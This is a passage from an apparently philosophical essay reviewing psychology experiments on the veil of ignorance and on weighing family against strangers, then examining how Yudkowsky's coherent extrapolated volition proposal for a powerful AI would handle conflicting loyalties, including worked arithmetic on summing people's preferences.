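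Making the numbers equal wouldn't help. If the choice were between one American and one Indian, a selfish person behind the veil would have an equal chance of being either, and so would have no preference. Someone who favours her compatriots only when the numbers are equal could therefore complete the exercise and find nothing to correct.

The result also depends on whom the experimenters place behind the veil, as when they told Americans to imagine that they might be Indian. PsyPost's *New study reveals how intellectual humility influences existentially relevant moral decisions* describes an experiment from the summer of 2020 with the opposite result. Researchers asked 1,032 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong whether it was acceptable for scientists to deliberately infect healthy volunteers with COVID-19 to test a vaccine. Those who first imagined being in the trial,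 with an equal chance of getting the vaccine or a placebo, tended to support it less. The researchers called this a veil of ignorance, but participants imagined themselves only as volunteers, who ran the risk, and not as the people whom an earlier vaccine might have saved.

### Older participants and the last ventilator

In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias* (2021), Huang, Greene and Bazerman, with Bernhard and another colleague, turned to a question on which people's own interests were easier to see. They asked Americans about a hospital with one ventilator left. A 65-year-old arrives first and a 25-year-old moments later, and whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80. The veil group imagined a 50 per cent chance of being each patient. Giving the ventilator to the older patient would then mean either living another 15 years or dying at 25, while giving it to the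 younger would mean either dying at 65 or living another 55 years.

In the first study, with 414 people, 66 per cent of the veil group then judged it acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient, against 53 per cent of the control group. In a replication the figures were 61 and 53 per cent. (The abstract gives 1,276 people for the replication, but the two groups add up to 1,256.)

The shift was largest among people aged 60 or over. Without the exercise, 33 per cent of them favoured giving the ventilator to the younger patient. After it, 62 per cent did, and older and younger participants no longer differed. The replication had only 110 people in this age group, so the size of the change is uncertain, but the shift is a plausible case of reflection removing a self-serving bias.

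It may also have removed concern for spouses and friends. Many 65-year-olds have a spouse and friends of about their own age, so a woman of 65 who objected to putting the young first may have been thinking of them as much as of herself. The studies cannot separate these two motives.

### Favouring the worst-off

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind (2023) used the veil to choose principles for an AI system. They recruited 2,508 people for five studies built around a game of harvesting trees. Each participant played in a group of four, though the other three members were really computer programs. The players' fields had very different numbers of trees, and a larger harvest earned a larger bonus. Participants chose the principle that an AI assistant would follow when helping with the harvest. The assistant could either help the players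 with the poorest fields or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the richest.

Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, and the others, who were behind the veil, did not. In the second study, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 2.6 times as high among people behind the veil. Three of the other studies had similar results, including one in which participants knew they were playing with bots. In the fifth study, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", though participants could still see charts of the outcomes. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant in that study.

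After the harvest, participants got a new field at random and said which principle they would choose for another round. The most informative answers came from those who now stood to gain by switching. Among these participants in the second study, 66 per cent of those who had chosen from behind the veil to help the worst-off stood by that choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had made it knowing their field. Of those who had chosen the largest harvest, only 29 per cent stood by a choice made behind the veil, and 33 per cent by one made knowing their field.

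The veil of ignorance led people to maximize the total in one set of experiments, much as Harsanyi had predicted, and to help the worst-off in another, much as Rawls had predicted. The results probably differed mainly because helping the worst-off meant a smaller total only in the harvest game. In the footbridge case, somebody dies either way, and in the charity case, somebody stays blind whichever charity gets the money. The worst outcome is therefore the same under both options, so a person who cares most about the worst-off has no objection to helping the larger number. In the ventilator case, she would even favor the utilitarian choice, because dying at 25 is worse than dying at 65.

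The instructions differed too. Huang's participants had to say what they wanted from a purely selfish point of view, whereas the harvesters could choose for any reason. Among people behind the veil in the first harvest study, mentioning fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in what they chose, while attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5 per cent. They gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying a decision made for other reasons.

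Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that their findings further support consequentialist approaches to ethics. This support seems weak, because a follower of Rawls's principle could have given the same answers in nearly all their dilemmas, and most people behind the veil in the harvest game chose against the larger total. But which of the two principles people prefer matters little for partiality, since both are impartial.

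### Less selfish and further apart

In both sets of experiments, the researchers offered two options and the veil moved people towards one of them. Kurschilgen (2023), in *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments*, let people move in different directions. Participants in his laboratory played a game in which one player, the dictator, made 36 choices about money for herself and a passive recipient. In each choice, one option earned her the most. She could instead give up ten tokens to raise the recipient's income in some choices, or to destroy part of it in others. She might destroy income out of spite, or because the recipient was richer and she wanted their incomes to be more equal.

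Some participants had to say what they found morally right before they knew whether they would be dictators or recipients. As dictators, they were 92 per cent more willing to give up money than those who had not been asked. Their choices were 33 per cent more polarized, because they gave up money for different aims. Judging by their moral opinions, 47 per cent of dictators wanted the largest total, 18 per cent wanted to help the worse-off player, 18 per cent wanted equality and 14 per cent thought it right to be selfish. Reflection moved men towards larger totals and women towards equality.

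Kurschilgen had predicted this with a simple model, in which each person's action is a weighted average of what pays best, what the group does and what she thinks right. If *w* is the share of the total weight that goes to her ideal, then for two people who differ only in their ideals, *x* and *y*:

difference between their actions = *w* × |*x* − *y*|

Suppose, ignoring the group, that one person's ideal is to add 4 to the recipient's income, another's is to take 4 away, and each would earn the most by doing nothing. If each gives their ideal a quarter of the weight, one adds 1 and the other takes 1 away, a difference of 2. If reflection raises that weight to a half, both become less selfish but agree less, because one now adds 2 and the other takes 2 away, a difference of 4.

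The game involved strangers, so it offers only suggestive evidence about families. But if the model is right, reflection might have a similar effect on people who disagree about loyalty. Someone who already agreed with Godwin might give more to famine relief, and someone who already thought her brother came first might do more for him. Both would spend less on themselves, but they might still disagree just as much about what they owed a brother.

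There is some evidence that uncertainty about one's role is enough to make people less selfish. In *Does a veil of ignorance trigger the inner Kantian in us* (2024, revised November 2025), Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe had participants decide whether to sell a "lemon", a bad product, to a willing buyer. Some decided before they knew whether they would be buyer or seller, and others knew they were sellers. The first group behaved less selfishly, whether the instructions used market or neutral language.

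The economists distinguished caring about the buyer from a Kantian concern, which is roughly the wish to act as one would want anyone in the same position to act. They suspected that imagining the roles reversed prompts the Kantian concern. Market language made people more selfish, and the economists estimated that it did so by weakening concern for the other person, while moral concern stayed about as strong. If these motives can vary separately, a woman might treat strangers better without caring more about them or less about her brother. Greene similarly told Suttie that the veil exercise needs no "warm fellow feeling for humanity".

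### Whether people can follow the instructions

These findings count as evidence about morality only if people behind the veil do what philosophers imagine them doing. *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments* argues that a judgement most people reach behind the veil gains support if the veil is effective and robust, and that experiments can also help test whether it is. An effective veil presumably has to stop people's own characteristics from influencing their answers.

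The ventilator studies give some reason for doubt. The percentages in the first study imply that 137 of the 286 people in the veil group failed at least one comprehension question, against 27 of the 292 in the control group. The veil group had to answer two questions correctly and the control group only one, but that hardly explains a failure rate five times as high. The researchers excluded these people from the main results. When they included them, the effect of the veil fell from about 13 percentage points to 9.

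Participants who passed may still not have set aside who they were. In the replication, when asked to imagine an equal chance of being either patient, 83 per cent of those aged 18 to 30 wanted the younger patient to have the ventilator, compared with 62 per cent of those aged 60 or over. Perhaps older people know better what the years after 65 are worth, and were reasoning correctly. But some of them may have kept thinking of themselves as the 65-year-old patient.

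Further evidence may come from *Making Morality Impartial*, a University of Graz project that is studying the veil experimentally. The philosopher Thomas Pölzler is leading it from October 2025 to September 2028, with research in Tokyo, Oxford and Wellington. Independent replications would be especially useful for the charity experiment, because it is the only one here in which the veil worked against a loyalty. The ventilator studies repeated the two-stage method successfully, but three of their five authors had also done the original experiments.

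### A brother among the people affected

In the harvest game, the dictator game and the sale of the lemon, participants had to choose between their own gain and other people's. A person who becomes less selfish in such a game has not necessarily become less partial. She might give her family what she used to keep for herself, and many people would call that unselfish. The footbridge case tests something different, since the participant gains nothing either way but has to overcome her reluctance to kill someone.

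The American who sends $200 to India acts against a loyalty to her compatriots. But she may feel as much for them as before, and have decided only that two cures matter more than one. Scheffler's view allows for this, because a special reason can be real and still be outweighed. The tie is also weak, and people can give up a preference for unknown Americans without much pain.

None of these experiments included a participant's own brother among the people affected. Suppose one did, and the brother needed the hospital's oxygen as badly as two strangers who could share it. If the participant imagined having an equal chance of being any of the three, she would want the doctor to save the two strangers. The exercise would leave out her grief, because it gives her no chance of being the sister. The experimenters could add her as a fourth person who might lose a brother, but most people would still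 prefer the better chance of staying alive.

The second stage would be more revealing, provided the experimenters asked what was right separately from what she would do. If she said it was right to save the strangers and that she would do it, she might still feel she had wronged her brother, so they would have to ask about that too. If she said it was right to save the strangers but she would save her brother anyway, she would be in much the same position as Wolf's mother, who hides her son from the police and knows it is wrong.

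## Evidence on how people weigh family against strangers, 2014 to 2026

The veil experiments left out the participants' own families. Other psychologists have studied family more directly, usually by describing someone who helps a relative or a stranger and asking participants what they think of the helper.

### Helping a stranger, and helping a stranger instead

McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020), in *What We Owe to Family*, ran five studies of this kind with American participants. In one story, John sees a woman moving into a flat down the hall and helps her with her furniture. She is either a stranger or a cousin he hasn't seen or spoken to in years. In other versions both women are moving in, and John helps only one of them. In the first study, 209 people rated how morally good characters like John were, from 1 to 7:

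| | Helps the stranger | Helps the relative |
|---|---|---|
| **Only one person needs help** | 6.27 | 6.07 |
| **Both need help** | 4.91 | 5.35 |

Participants gave people slightly more credit for helping a stranger than for helping a relative, but less credit if they helped the stranger instead of the relative. The penalty for passing over a relative appeared in all five studies. The extra credit for helping a stranger was less reliable. In everyday settings it was significant only in the first two studies, although it reappeared when the researchers pooled their results. The same researchers published a follow-up with 1,310 people in 2021. *Relationship-Based Motives for Helping*, a later set of studies, reports that the follow-up again found less approval for people who helped strangers instead of relatives, and that it attributed the extra credit to the idea that helping a stranger goes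 beyond what others expect.

People also thought worse of John if he stayed in and played video games while his cousin carried her own furniture than if he ignored a stranger. In the fourth study, the averages were 4.28 and 4.80 respectively on a nine-point scale where 5 was neutral. Characters who helped a stranger instead of a relative scored 5.80, still on the good side of neutral, although participants thought they had done less to fulfil their obligations.

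The preference for relatives reversed when the helper had a job that called for impartiality. In the fifth study, for example, a professor has time to meet only one of two students, one of whom is her cousin's daughter. Characters in such roles scored 4.65 on the seven-point scale for choosing the stranger and 4.30 for choosing the relative. Characters in everyday settings scored 4.56 for choosing the stranger and 5.33 for choosing the relative.

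These results are awkward for partialists who think special obligations come from a shared history, because John and his cousin have hardly any. McManus and colleagues made the relatives distant to separate kinship from closeness and past favours, and participants still thought kinship made a difference. Perhaps they were imagining what the rest of the family would say. If they did believe that blood ties alone create duties, that is the kind of belief evolutionary arguments give most reason to doubt.

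People's views about motives also differ somewhat from what Stocker's story of the hospital visitor would suggest. In the first study of *Relationship-Based Motives for Helping*, 199 people rated the moral goodness of four motives from 1 to 6. Helping because it was the right thing to do scored highest (5.44), followed by wanting to show the other person that one cares (5.14), wanting to strengthen the relationship (4.55), and wanting to look good (3.23). Stocker's patient wanted a visitor who came out of friendship, but these participants were rating morality and were not the ones being helped.

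### Who makes a good friend

*The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies, with 2,086 participants in total, in which people's judgements about morality clearly differed from their judgements about friendship. In one dilemma, a woman can spend her weekend cheering up her lonely mother or rebuilding houses for families who lost theirs in a flood. In another, a grandmother can pay for her grandson's car repairs or give the money to a health charity working in poor countries. Between 63 and 85 per cent of participants, depending on the study, said the woman should help her relative.

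In the first study, participants used seven-point scales to rate women who had chosen to help either a relative or strangers. They considered the two equally moral, with averages of 5.91 and 5.93 respectively. But they thought the woman who helped strangers was less loyal (4.64 against 6.55), somewhat less trustworthy (5.60 against 6.02), and a worse friend and spouse. They also thought she would make a better president, a result that recurred in the second study but not in the last two. These ratings support Wolf's claim that a person can be morally admirable without being the person one would most like to have around. In the fourth study, which presented each opinion without acknowledging the reasons on the other side, participants also rated the impartial person as slightly less moral.

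The doubts about loyalty did not affect how people treated an impartial stranger when money was at stake. In the second study, participants could send up to 30 cents to a partner, who received double the amount and could return some of it. They sent about 18.5 cents on average, whether the partner had sided with the family or with the strangers. In the third study, 71 per cent of participants cooperated with a partial partner in a prisoner's dilemma and 72 per cent with an impartial one. This is reasonable, because someone who treats strangers as well as friends may be a disappointing friend, but strangers have no reason to trust them less.

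Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Impartial Beneficence on Bystander Cooperation Behavior*, found that participants were less willing to cooperate with someone who favoured saving a stranger over a parent. In their dilemma, a modern version of Godwin's fire, a firefighter can save either his mother or a famous peace negotiator who would go on to save many lives. The 1,378 participants, recruited through a Chinese survey platform, learned which rescue their partner in a game favoured. In the first experiment, they put an average of 51 of their 100 tokens into a shared project if the partner favoured saving the negotiator, and 56 if the partner favoured saving the mother. In the second, they could entrust up to ten tokens to the partner, and gave an average of 4.4 to those who favoured the negotiator and 6.1 to those who favoured the mother. They also saw the impartial partner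 as much less warm but no less competent.

The two sets of results may differ because the countries differ, or because saying that a man should let his mother burn is more alarming than refusing to pay for a car repair. Either way, the studies measure only the social penalty for impartial opinions. That penalty could still affect what people conclude when they reflect, because a person who expects to lose friends over an impartial opinion has a motive to find fault with it. Everett and colleagues suggest that non-consequentialist intuitions may have spread because people preferred partners who had them. They admit that the equal treatment in their games is a problem for using this explanation to account for favouring one's family.

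### Measuring impartial beneficence

In their third experiment, Xu and colleagues found no significant drop in cooperation among participants who themselves scored high on impartial beneficence. This is one of two parts of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*. The other part measures willingness to harm some people for the benefit of more. For impartial beneficence, people say how far they agree, from 1 to 7, with five statements:

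- One must sacrifice a leg if that is the only way to save someone's life in an emergency.
- People should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone whose kidneys have failed.
- People should care equally about everyone on the planet, and not favour those who are close to them.
- Failing to help is as wrong as doing harm.
- It is wrong to keep money one doesn't need if it could do a great deal of good elsewhere.

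Among 960 people who took an online survey, the average score was 3.75, slightly below the midpoint of 4, and 16 per cent scored 5 or more. But only one of the five statements, the one about equal care, mentions people close to the agent. Someone who answers 1 to that statement and 6 to the other four averages 5, so she would count as strongly impartial even though she firmly rejects equal concern. She is unselfish, and may be entirely devoted to her family. High scores alone therefore can't show that people have given up partiality.

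### What thinking about reasons does

None of this work asked people to reflect harder. Psychologists have often tested the effect of reflection by hurrying participants or giving them something to memorise while they judge cases like the footbridge dilemma. If reflection makes people favour the greater good, both methods should make them less likely to approve of sacrificing one person to save five. Reviewing this research, Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) report that time pressure reduced approval in some studies, increased it in others and made no difference in the rest.

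*Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports experiments in which some participants followed their gut reactions, while others had to think of reasons that would justify their answers and expected to explain some of them afterwards. Everyone judged 48 dilemmas, twelve stories in four versions each. The versions varied whether a moral norm forbade the action or called for it, and whether acting would do more good than harm or more harm than good.

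From the pattern of answers, the researchers estimated three numbers between 0 and 1. In their model, a person decides by the consequences with probability *C*. If she doesn't, she follows the norm with probability *N*. If she does neither, she favours doing nothing with probability *I*. In a case like the footbridge, where acting does more good but breaks a norm, the probability that she approves of acting is

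*C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*)

In the first experiment, *C*, *N* and *I* were 0.20, 0.40 and 0.48 for people who followed their gut reactions, which makes the probability about 0.45. For people who thought about reasons, they were 0.19, 0.49 and 0.44, which makes it about 0.42. Footbridge cases alone would show little difference between the groups, although people who thought about reasons were clearly more sensitive to norms.

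*N* rose in all three experiments, which had 165, 249 and 503 participants. *C* rose only in the second. The third experiment also included people who took a moment to think about their intuitions. Their sensitivity to norms did not rise, so the effect seems to come from looking for reasons, not just from pausing.

This is evidence against the idea that thinking harder makes people care more about consequences. It isn't direct evidence for loyalty, because *N* reflects whether an action would cause or prevent immediate harm, not what people owe their relatives. Reflection might similarly strengthen people's adherence to a rule such as "look after your parents", but it might also strengthen their adherence to "treat everyone equally". Expecting to explain themselves may also have led participants to choose answers that are easy to defend to a stranger. Singer thought that having to justify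 oneself to others pushes people towards impartiality, but here it seems to have pushed them towards familiar rules.

### When someone close has done wrong

Experiments in which a friend or relative has behaved badly provide better evidence about loved ones. *Punish or Protect?* (Weidman, Sowden and colleagues, 2020) reports ten studies with 2,847 people. Participants expected to protect people close to them who had committed theft or sexual harassment, especially when the offence was serious. Self-distancing, which means considering one's own situation as an outside observer would, made them less inclined to do so, but only when the offence was serious.

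Smith and Firth recommended consulting an outside observer, so of these experiments, this one probably comes closest to testing whether their advice weakens loyalty. It did weaken one form of loyalty, the willingness to shield a brother from the police. But that is a very particular kind of favour, and someone who decides against it might still visit him in prison every week.

In *What we would (but shouldn't) do for those we love* (2021), Soter, Berg and colleagues asked 2,002 people separately what they would do in such cases and what they morally should do. Participants thought they morally should protect close others more than distant ones, so they did not see morality as simply impartial. But like the mother in Wolf's example, they said they would protect close others far more than they should.

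Reflection could therefore make people less partial without changing their moral beliefs, by bringing what they would do closer to what they already think they should do. This may have happened in the self-distancing experiments, since they measured what people expected to do. To show that reflection undermines special obligations, researchers would have to find that answers about what people *should* do also became more impartial.

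### Kidney donors and the people closest to them

If concern for strangers drives out concern for one's own, the effect should be visible in people who have made large sacrifices for strangers. In *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality*, Amormino, Kagel and colleagues (2024) studied 59 people who had each given a kidney to a stranger, along with 71 controls. Each participant brought the friend, partner or relative they were closest to.

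Participants listed people they knew by closeness, from 1 for the closest to 50, with 100 standing for a nameless stranger. They then made choices such as whether to give the closest person $145 or to give that person and number 50 $75 each. The even split leaves the closest person with $70 less so that someone the participant barely knows gets $75. Participants knew that one of their choices would be paid out at a tenth of its value. The donors were more likely than the controls to split the money evenly.

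This split is a better measure of impartiality than donating a kidney, because the burden of donation falls mostly on the donor herself. It also closely resembles the philosophers' test in which an agent can give *x* units of good to a friend or *x* + 1 to a stranger. Many of the donors seem to have treated their closest friend and a distant acquaintance almost as impartially as Godwin would have wanted, at least with small sums.

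The researchers found no statistically significant association between impartiality and the quality of the close relationship, which they measured with questions about satisfaction, intimacy and reliability. So people may not judge impartial people they know as poorly as they judge impartial characters in stories. One reason may be that the donors' closest companions were also more impartial than the controls' companions, and so were unlikely to resent the donors' impartiality.

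With so few pairs, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. It also included only pairs in which both people agreed to take part, so a donor whose marriage had ended over her generosity would presumably have brought someone else. Still, it shows that a person can share evenly between those she loves and near-strangers and have a close relationship. The donors may have been impartial before they thought about it, so the study doesn't show that reflection made them that way.

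### People who reflect for a living

Moral philosophers have spent far more time thinking about these questions than any experiment could require. Kahane and colleagues gave their scale to 81 of them, more than half of whom were graduate students. Years spent in philosophy had almost no correlation with impartial beneficence (0.08). The two parts of the scale had a correlation of 0.75 among the philosophers, compared with 0.14 in a sample of the public, which means that the philosophers usually accepted both halves of utilitarianism or rejected both. Philosophical training may make people more consistent without making them more impartial. But the correlation was already 0.74 among the graduate students, so perhaps philosophy attracts people who care about consistency.

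Philosophers have not come to agree either. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 37 per cent accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32 per cent towards deontology and 31 per cent towards consequentialism. The survey had no question about partiality, and someone who holds any of these views can approve of parents who put their children first. But if careful thought reliably led to Godwin's conclusions, one would expect consequentialism to rank higher than third.

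Changing people's opinions may also do little to change their behavior. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared 198 ethicists with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments on eight matters, including giving to charity and staying in touch with one's mother. Ethicists held somewhat stricter views about charity, but they did not behave unequivocally better than both other groups on any of the eight matters, so their stricter views did not clearly lead them to do more for strangers. On charity, the link between what people believed and what they did was weakest among the ethicists.

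McManus and colleagues report that Singer gives away 40 per cent of his income, but that when his mother developed Alzheimer's disease he spent more on her care than his own arguments allowed. He said that perhaps it was harder than he had thought, "because it is different when it's your mother". This could be an admission of weakness or the discovery of a reason to favour her. Williams would surely have preferred the second reading, but Singer's behaviour is consistent with either.

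### Whether wider concern replaces closer concern

Law and colleagues (2026) found that whether people with wider concern cared less about those close to them depended on how concern was measured. When people could rate their concern for each group freely, those with wider concern cared no less about the people close to them. When people had a limited number of points to distribute across the groups, those with wider concern gave fewer points to the people close to them.

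Both methods influence the results. Participants who rate freely can give everyone top marks, but those who divide a fixed number of points can give one group more only by giving another less. If a woman has 100 points and gives strangers ten more than before, she must take ten from someone else, even if she loves her family as much as ever.

Both methods still reflect real life. Affection is much like the free ratings, since a woman who starts to care about refugees need not become less fond of her brother. Money and free evenings are more like the points, because they are limited. The same contrast explains why John earns a little extra credit for helping a stranger, but not when his cousin needs him too. On the whole, the evidence suggests that people can gain impartial concern without losing partial concern, and that the two compete when resources are scarce. Even when strangers take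 priority, the special reason to help one's own may still exist and only be outweighed, as Scheffler's view allows.

McManus and colleagues suggest that people who want to increase giving to distant strangers should describe the good a donation would do without drawing attention to what the donor's family would lose. This may well raise more money, but it works by keeping donors from thinking about the choice that Godwin and Singer wanted them to face.

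## Extrapolated volition and conflicting loyalties, 2004 to 2026

People who choose goals for a very powerful AI can't ignore the question of how to weigh family against strangers, as a donor can, because the AI will have to treat both somehow. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) wanted to leave the question to humanity. He thought no programmer was wise enough to write down moral principles for everyone, so he proposed that the AI predict what people would want after idealized reflection and act on whatever they would then agree about. He called this goal coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV.

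### What people would want, and how far to trust the prediction

Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but in another sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls that his *volition*. It is easy to predict, because Fred would change his mind as soon as someone opened the boxes. It is much harder to predict whether a mother would still want her daughter to come first after centuries of thought. Yudkowsky's AI would attempt such predictions for everyone alive, by asking what they would wish for if they:

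- knew more
- thought faster
- were more like the people they wish they were
- had grown up farther together.

It would also respect their wishes about which of their desires to extrapolate. Yudkowsky offers three rough measures of how much a prediction is worth:

- **Spread** is unpredictability. A man's volition has a lot of spread if he might equally well end up agreeing with Godwin or with Ross.
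- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. A woman is muddled if she would be furious with the AI for saving her brother before two strangers, and just as furious if it saved the strangers.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree. At a medium distance she would need long education and argument first, and at a long distance she could make no sense of it.

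The AI acts where volitions *cohere*, that is, where many people clearly and strongly want the same thing and few strongly oppose it. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear wish of 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled wish of 60 per cent. It is easier to stop the AI from doing something than to get it to act, because distance, muddle and spread weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". Yudkowsky accepted that people might want nothing coherent, in which case the AI should not force an answer.

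Within days, he worried that requiring broad agreement for every change might make it too hard to replace a flawed procedure with a better one, so he no longer insisted on building these rules in from the start. But acting on agreement remained central to the proposal. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want it to, but should not intervene over pizza toppings, on which people might never agree.

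CEV is impartial about whose volitions count. Yudkowsky imagines Dennis, who thinks he should own the world. Anyone may advise Yudkowsky on whom the AI should listen to, but Yudkowsky will delete the adviser's name from the advice before reading it. Dennis's advice then gives nobody a reason to choose Dennis. This is second-order impartiality, and it leaves open whether the people whose volitions count would want the AI to treat all children alike.

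### What each condition would do to a loyalty

Knowing more would weaken loyalties that depend on false beliefs, such as a patriot's belief in an invented history or a man's inflated opinion of his friends. But the mother would also learn more about her daughter. Arbital describes the relevant knowledge as covering facts and likely outcomes, so this condition resembles the omniscience of Firth's ideal observer. Knowing more would by itself make people impartial only if impartiality were a truth they could learn.

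Thinking faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better, would let people consider more arguments and notice more contradictions. This doesn't favour impartiality in advance, because someone who found that a principle conflicted with a loyalty could revise either one, as in reflective equilibrium.

The wish to be a better person would have more effect, though mainly on hatred. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, but he also hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If the AI extrapolates that hope, Fred's hatred fades and his plan horrifies him. A man who despises foreigners and is ashamed of it might change in the same way. Some people might also become less willing to shield a guilty friend, since participants in experiments say they would protect people close to them more than they should. The wish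 would probably not weaken parents' love for their children, because few parents wish they loved their children less.

Of the conditions in Yudkowsky's proposal, that people had grown up farther together is the most likely to build in impartiality. He included it because people develop through contact with one another, and he wanted the prediction to reflect the social forces that make them nicer. Such contact could carry people up Singer's escalator towards impartiality, or it could widen their concern without making them impartial. On Kolodny's view, a woman who had grown up with everyone on earth would have special reasons to care for all of them. But she has not, and a partialist could fairly object if the AI acted as though she had, because it would be replacing her actual relationships with imaginary ones.

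The last condition protects loyalty because the AI asks whether Fred wants a desire included in his volition before it works out what he would want. If a mother insists that her love for her daughter is not a bias to correct, the AI has a reason to leave that love in place. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe someone choosing a birthday present for a partner. This person suspects that after countless years of ethical reflection they could no longer justify giving the partner's interests special importance, but they might still buy the present. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that many people would see their idealized selves as alien and ignore what those selves advised.

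Much depends on whether the AI follows the mother's current wishes or the wishes she would have after reflection. If it follows her current wishes, she can protect her loyalty before anyone has tested it, but after reflection she may no longer want to protect it. Williams's worry about detached reflection applies here too, since the further the AI extrapolates from her current views, the less obvious it is that the result is still her own view.

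### What the AI would inherit

If impartialists are right about where reflection leads, nearly everyone's volition would cohere around something like Sidgwick's principle of benevolence. The AI might still leave children with their parents, but only for the reasons Hare's archangel would give. Most parents today would need a lot of persuading, so the conclusion would lie at a medium distance or further. Under Yudkowsky's rules, the AI would hesitate to reorganise family life, but it might listen to a warning that people would come to regret some of their favouritism.

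Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", one person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or stop it. A judge who saw parents treating their own children like any others might well stop it. But Yudkowsky also asked whether people in the past should have a veto over the future. He thought even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Horror at impartial parents could be a similar mistake or a sign that the extrapolation had gone wrong, and the judge would have no easy way to tell which.

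Impartialists could also be right about morality but wrong that reflection leads people to impartiality. CEV would not help them in that case, because the AI would follow what people would want on reflection, whether or not it is right. Yudkowsky replied that the extrapolation would include any moral argument that would convince everyone who heard it with an open mind, but he did not expect to find one.

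If partialists are right and people keep their loyalties, the AI cannot simply adopt them. A mother wants *her* child to do well, and the AI has no child. It has to turn billions of agent-relative aims into a single course of action, and loyalty to one's own child doesn't include a rule for doing that.

### Adding up the love of ten people

The simplest method is addition. Suppose that ten people each give weight 1 to every child's welfare, except that they give weight 10 to a child they love. If *k* of the ten love a child, the child's total is

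10*k* + (10 − *k*) = 10 + 9*k*

A child loved by five people gets a total weight of 55, and a child loved by nobody gets 10. The AI would save the first child over five unloved children, whose weights add up to 50, but it would save six unloved children over the first child. If the same number of people love each child, the totals are equal. For example, if two people love each child, every child gets 28. The AI would then be impartial between the children, even though none of the ten people is impartial.

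Family love may make almost no difference to the sum when the group is large. Suppose each of eight billion people gives a weight of 10 to a child they love and 1 to any other child. A child with ten devoted relatives would get 8,000,000,090, and an orphan would get 8,000,000,000. If people instead gave other children a weight of one billionth, the first child would get about 108 and the orphan 8. Reflection could therefore make the sum far more impartial just by making people care a little more about strangers, even if they loved their own children as much as ever.

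Loyalty to a country doesn't disappear in the same way, because countries' populations differ so much. If everyone gives weight 10 to compatriots' children and 1 to the rest, a child in a country with a fifth of the world's population gets an average weight of 2.8 per person, while a child in a country with a thousandth of it gets 1.009. Adding up patriots' wishes therefore gives more weight to children in populous countries, though hardly any patriot thinks children matter more because they live in one.

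Yudkowsky hoped that extrapolation would favour love over hatred. He wrote that Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other have opposed wishes, while Gandhi and Martin Luther King love everyone, so their wishes add up. Simply adding everyone's wishes doesn't guarantee this result. Suppose that six people belong to one group and four to another, and that each person gives weight 10 to each child in their own group and −10 to each child in the other. The larger group's children get 60 − 40 = 20 each, and the smaller group's get 40 − 60 = −20. An AI that only added these weights would count harm to the smaller group's children as an improvement. Yudkowsky's coherence rule is much safer here, because the four people's strong opposition would block a plan to harm their group's children.

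There is still a formal argument for adding. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) starts from the principle that if everyone ranks one option at least as high as another, the group should too. Under the paper's assumptions, which include sufficiently diverse preferences, the group's utility *u*₀ must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities:

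*u*₀ = α₁*u*₁ + α₂*u*₂ + … + αₙ*u*ₙ + β

The weights α can't be negative, but the principle doesn't require them to be equal. Equal weights need a separate argument for impartiality, such as the one Harsanyi built into his observer's equal chances. The paper also proves that if no account of the probabilities is most plausible to everyone, the group has to ignore some people's preferences, even when people's beliefs differ only slightly. Yudkowsky's first condition might help, since people who knew more would probably share more of their beliefs.

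### Leaving out wishes about other people

The child loved by five people gets so much weight because the AI counts those people's wishes about her. In 1977 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what a person gets for herself, from external preferences, about what others get. He objected that counting both lets some people count more than once, since a popular person benefits from her admirers' preferences as well as her own.

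If the AI leaves out external preferences, it drops all the weights that the ten people gave to other people's welfare. Only the children's own wishes remain, so the child whom five people love has no advantage over the child whom nobody loves. Arbital's version of CEV extrapolates even very young children, so the AI would still have their wishes to count.

But this method achieves impartiality by ignoring everyone's concern for anyone else. Arbital's version does not extrapolate animals' volitions, and protects animals only because some people care strongly about them. Without external preferences, animals and future generations would lose that protection. Singer's wish that refugees be fed would be ignored along with a mother's wish that her daughter come first.

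Some wishes are also hard to classify as personal or external preferences. A mother who wants to bring up her own daughter has a wish about both her own life and the girl's. Dworkin himself thought the two kinds of preference could be bound up together. If the AI classes her wish as personal, it counts her love after all, but if it classes the wish as external, it counts no loss to her when it moves the girl to slightly better parents nearby.

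### Three ways to settle a conflict between two parents

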